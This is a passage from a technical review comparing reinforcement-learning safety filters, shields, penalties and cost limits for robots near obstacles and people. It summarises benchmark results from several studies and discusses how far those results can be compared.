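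*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, with a perfect filter, the choice of correction does not affect the best achievable reward. The differences in these benchmarks must therefore come from imperfect filters or from how well the algorithms learn with each method.

### Penalties and recorded actions

A constant penalty for each intervention gave the best average results with both replacement and projection. It helped most with the list version of PPO, where projection's reward rose from -0.34 to -0.24 and its intervention rate fell from 46% to 2%. With TD3 and SAC, the penalty changed the reward for projection and random replacement by at most 0.03.

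In the benchmark, when the list version of PPO, an on-policy algorithm, used random replacement and recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one, the intervention rate rose from 2% to 82% and the reward fell from -0.13 to -0.42. On the pendulum, where almost every other configuration worked, continuous PPO with projection scored -1.14 when it recorded executed actions.

### Limits on torque and power

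*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 variants of TD3 and SAC on a simulated two-joint arm and three legged robots. The constraints limited joint torque or power. These limits are easier to enforce than a minimum distance from an obstacle, because the filter can check an action using the present state, without predicting later ones.

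Most variants used projection and differed in how the training algorithm accounted for it. The other four used one of two other mappings into the permitted set. Alpha-projection moves a forbidden action towards a point inside the permitted set until it reaches the edge, and leaves permitted actions unchanged. Radial squashing shrinks all actions towards the centre, so it works much like the ray mask.

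The table gives the average reward of some TD3 variants over ten training runs. Higher is better.

| Robot and constraint | Projection, executed action recorded | Projection, proposal recorded | Same, with penalty | Alpha-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, torque | -4.7 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Running robot, power | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 | 9,165 | 8,736 |
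| Two-legged walker, power | 1,479 | 4,460 | 4,898 | 4,071 | 4,341 |
| One-legged hopper, power | 3,151 | 3,354 | 3,295 | 3,265 | 3,305 |

Recording only the executed action did badly on the first three tasks, probably because the critic got no data on forbidden proposals. This was especially harmful under the arm's torque limit, which permits only about 4% of the full action range, so an untrained policy's proposals are nearly always forbidden. With the loosest power limit on the same arm, recording the executed action worked as well as recording the proposal.

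This partly conflicts with Krasowski and colleagues' quadcopter results, in which TD3 with projection did slightly better when it recorded the executed action (-0.21 compared with -0.25). The strictness of the constraint may explain why the studies disagree, but neither varied it in a way that would show whether it does.

Kasaura and colleagues recommend starting with SAC, treating the projection as part of the environment and recording the proposed actions. This approach ranked among the top three in most conditions, with or without a penalty. Making the projection a layer of the policy did not improve results significantly, and it was so much slower that they left it out of the main tests on legged robots and tried it only with smaller training batches.

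The alternative mappings needed less computation than such a layer but were less reliable than the table suggests. On the arm with a torque limit that depended on the joint angle, radial squashing with SAC scored -2.3, while the simple approach scored 18.2.

Markgraf and colleagues later extended this comparison to state-dependent safety constraints and stochastic policies. The simple approach remained a good baseline, but a filter inside the policy could match or beat it with a suitable remedy.

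### Avoiding emergency stops around moving obstacles

None of these benchmarks tests the methods with moving obstacles. Thumm and colleagues tested their braking shield in three settings: a mobile robot among fixed hazards, the same robot among moving objects, and a six-joint arm beside a person. Because the shield was already in place to prevent collisions, they compared ways to reduce how often it made emergency stops.

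Two of these methods change the policy's action before the robot executes it. They plan the whole action followed by an emergency stop, then compute the region the robot could occupy in that time and the region the obstacles could occupy. If the regions overlap, the shield might have to interrupt the action, so the method searches for another one.

Proactive replacement draws actions at random from the full action range and executes the first one that passes the same check. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the robot executes a neutral action, such as not moving.

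Proactive projection tries to preserve the direction of the proposal:

1. Enlarge the space the obstacles could occupy by the radius of the robot, so that the robot can count as a point.
2. Draw a straight line from the robot's position to the place where the planned motion would end.
3. Find the longest stretch of this line, starting from the robot, that stays outside the enlarged space.
4. Plan a motion to the end of that stretch and check it in full. If it fails, shorten the stretch and try again, up to a set number of times.

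Suppose a cart's planned motion ends 0.6 m ahead, but the enlarged space around a person begins after 0.45 m. The method moves the target back to 0.45 m. If the cart is already inside this space, it heads for the nearest point outside. This projection is looser than a quadratic program because it searches for a nearby destination, usually only along one line, rather than the nearest safe action.

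In the navigation tasks, proactive projection greatly reduced emergency stops around fixed and moving obstacles, but slightly lowered reward. When the robot arm worked beside a person, proactive projection and proactive replacement both cut emergency stops from 2.5% of the arm's actions to about 0.25%, or from about ten per episode to one. Proactive replacement did not reduce performance, and proactive projection reduced it slightly.

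The lower figure includes only emergency stops, not the actions that the proactive methods changed in advance. It shows that the arm moved more smoothly, but not that the policy proposed fewer unsafe actions.

### Penalties and cost limits behind a shield

Thumm and colleagues also tried to teach the policy to avoid emergency stops by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each stop in a navigation task with moving objects. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to avoid the shield above all else and performed far worse on the task. Krasowski and colleagues needed no careful tuning for their balancing tasks, so a constant penalty's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

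A PID-Lagrangian algorithm can adjust the penalty automatically. Thumm and colleagues tested one by giving each emergency stop a cost of 1 and limiting the total cost. The algorithm earned less reward than proactive projection in the navigation tasks. When the robot worked beside the person, the algorithm never produced a policy that both performed well and needed few stops, even after an exhaustive search for better settings. They attribute this failure to the task's greater complexity.

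The shield prevented collisions in every version, so this failure is not evidence that cost limits are bad at preventing them. The same algorithm did help with a constraint that the shield could not enforce, making the robot touch the wrong button much less often in the tasks with buttons.

In the navigation tasks, the shield used the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy received only simulated laser scanner readings. Thumm and colleagues call the comparison with unshielded policies fair because all the policies had the same sensors, which is reasonable for judging how well the policies learned. But the shielded robots relied on exact obstacle positions to avoid collisions. The unshielded robots did not have this information, and a real robot would have to get it from its own sensors.

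The trained policies also ran on a real arm near a person. The arm consistently completed its task with the shield alone and moved more smoothly with either proactive method.

### Tables, shelves, a second robot and a person

ATACOM lets the policy choose only among directions that respect the constraints. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks with TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms. In two tasks, an arm had to reach a target near a table or inside a shelf. In the third, the robot had to cross a room while another robot drove around without avoiding it. In the fourth, the robot had to deliver a cup of water while a person worked at the same table.

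The experiments on the first three tasks compared ATACOM with unsafeguarded SAC and with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. The safety layer used the same constraint functions as ATACOM instead of learning its own, and each method was trained 25 times on each task. ATACOM was also combined with a non-learning controller that heads straight for the target.

Learning with ATACOM gave the best results on the table and shelf tasks. The fixed controller got stuck against joint limits or behind parts of the furniture, so avoiding collisions was not enough to complete the task.

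In the room with the second robot, the policy trained with ATACOM came closer to its goal than the one with the safety layer and had far fewer collisions. The safety layer needed a larger fixed margin to cope with the moving obstacle. The fixed controller with ATACOM did even better than the learned policy. Heading straight for the target works well in an open room, and an obstacle that drives away cannot trap the robot for long.

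Liu and colleagues tested only ATACOM with the person, because the other methods had already done worse on easier tasks. The person's movements came from motion-capture recordings. Training averaged 9.2 collisions over 2 million steps, or about one every 217,000 steps. The trained policy ended 14 cm from its target on average and spilled the water in about four episodes during 10,000 test steps. These results show that ATACOM can handle the task, but not whether it does so better than a filter would.

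Liu and colleagues ran 25 real-robot trials at a bookcase and 25 with a person who was told to ignore the robot. At the bookcase, the arm reached each of two targets in 90% of attempts. With the person, it delivered the cup without spilling in 96% of trials, and its minimum distance from the person averaged 18.5 cm. There were no collisions in either experiment, but if the trials were independent, 25 without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. The robot also had accurate positions from a motion-capture system, which most workplaces lack.

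### Filters for finished policies among moving hazards

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* reports a more recent controlled comparison of several filters, which were added to vision-language-action models without retraining them. OSCBF, one of the rival filters, works on the arm's torques. The table gives the share of episodes with each outcome. "Safe success" means the robot completed its task without a collision.

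| Filter | Collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | – | 44.9% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than either of the other two methods. Its lead over AEGIS in safe success was not statistically significant. Task success hardly changed, but the test was not precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 3 percentage points. According to the paper, the OSCBF result doesn't show that filtering torques protects less, because the two filters used different outlines of the robot.

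More than a quarter of episodes with moving obstacles included a collision, even with the best filter. In Spalter and colleagues' test with a fixed block, a projection filter reduced collisions to zero. The difference is consistent with the larger margins that moving obstacles require, but the tests also used different robots, policies and sensors.

Training the policy together with its filter might do better than adding one afterwards. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, put a barrier filter inside the policy and let the policy decide how cautious the filter should be. Besides an action, the policy outputs a safety margin and a risk level $\beta$. The filter then considers the worst share $\beta$ of the obstacle's possible motions and requires the barrier condition to hold on average over that share. This average is called conditional value at risk. If the uncertainty follows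 a normal distribution, the requirement is

$$\mu-\frac{\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)\bigr)}{\beta}\,\sigma\ \ge\ 0$$

where $\mu$ is the average amount by which the action satisfies the barrier condition and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The functions $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the idealised cart is 1.0 m from an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The obstacle approaches at 0.2 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If the cart ignored the uncertainty, it could drive at up to 0.3 m/s. With $\beta=0.5$ the limit is 0.22 m/s, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.12 m/s. If a person might either keep walking or turn, the filter applies the requirement to each possibility, and the stricter one sets the limit. The requirement remains linear in the action, so the filter still solves a quadratic program.

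Wang and colleagues report that their method had the best overall safety and generalisation of those they compared in simulated crowds. Their policy also learns its own risk level and margin, so joint training may not be the reason for any advantage over an ordinary filter.

### Which results can be compared

Comparisons within one study are the most reliable, provided the methods differ in only one respect. Krasowski and colleagues came close to this when they compared replacement, projection and masking, as did Thumm and colleagues when they compared ways to reduce emergency stops. Yang and colleagues' test of policies trained with and without a filter is similarly well controlled. The comparison of Park and colleagues' DODGER with competing methods is less well controlled, because the methods also used different penalties and value estimates.

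Figures from different papers measure different things, even when they have the same name:

- **Violations.** Liu and colleagues count any collision, whereas Thumm and Althoff's shield permits a person to walk into a stationary arm. The definition can change a result a great deal. When *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* counts only episodes with a recorded contact between robot and hazard, the collision rate across all test conditions is 13.2% with its filter and 53.9% without one.
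- **Interventions.** A filter's rate may count every changed action or only emergency stops. A mask has no equivalent, so Krasowski and colleagues measured how the size of the safe action set changed instead.
- **Task success.** In Liu and colleagues' bookcase trials, the gripper had to stay within 10 cm of the target for 2 s. Other studies report total reward, which has no meaning outside its own task.

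The table below collects results from this section and earlier ones. Only rows from the same study and task are directly comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study and method | Information needed | Violations | Interventions | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed constraints** | | | | |
| Spoor and colleagues, plain Lagrangian, navigation with a cost limit of 10 | A cost for each step | Average cost of 9.1 per run | None | Reward of 6.6 |
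| Krasowski and colleagues, random replacement, quadcopter | Motion model, limits on disturbances | None | 0–23% of steps | Best on average |
| Same, projection | Same | None | 12–52% of steps | Lower on average |
| Same, masking | Same, and a large part of the safe action set | None | – | Lower on average |
| Kasaura and colleagues, projection with SAC, joint limits | Exact limit on each action | None | – | Top three in most conditions |
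| Spalter and colleagues, projection added after training, arm and block | Positions of arm and block | None in 300 episodes | – | 83–100% success |
| Liu and colleagues, ATACOM, real bookcase | Constraint gradients, motion capture | None in 25 trials | – | 90% success for each target |
| **Moving obstacles** | | | | |
| Thumm and colleagues, braking shield, arm beside a person | Person's position and limits on their motion | None | 2.5% of actions | Good |
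| Same, with proactive replacement | Same | None | About 0.25%, emergency stops only | No loss |
| Same, with proactive projection | Same | None | About 0.25%, emergency stops only | Slight loss |
| Same, with PID-Lagrangian | Same, and a cost for each stop | None | – | No good policy |
| Kiemel and colleagues, learned evasion, arm and reaching person | Simulation of the next 2 s | One collision every 72 s | 4.5–7.5% of steps | Not tested, random task policy |
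| Liu and colleagues, ATACOM, simulated person | Person's position and velocity | 9.2 collisions in 2 million training steps | – | 14 cm from target |
| Same, real person | Same, from motion capture | None in 25 trials | – | 96% success |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, filter added after training | Estimated hazard positions | Collisions in 27.3% of episodes | – | 61.4% success, 50.4% without a collision |
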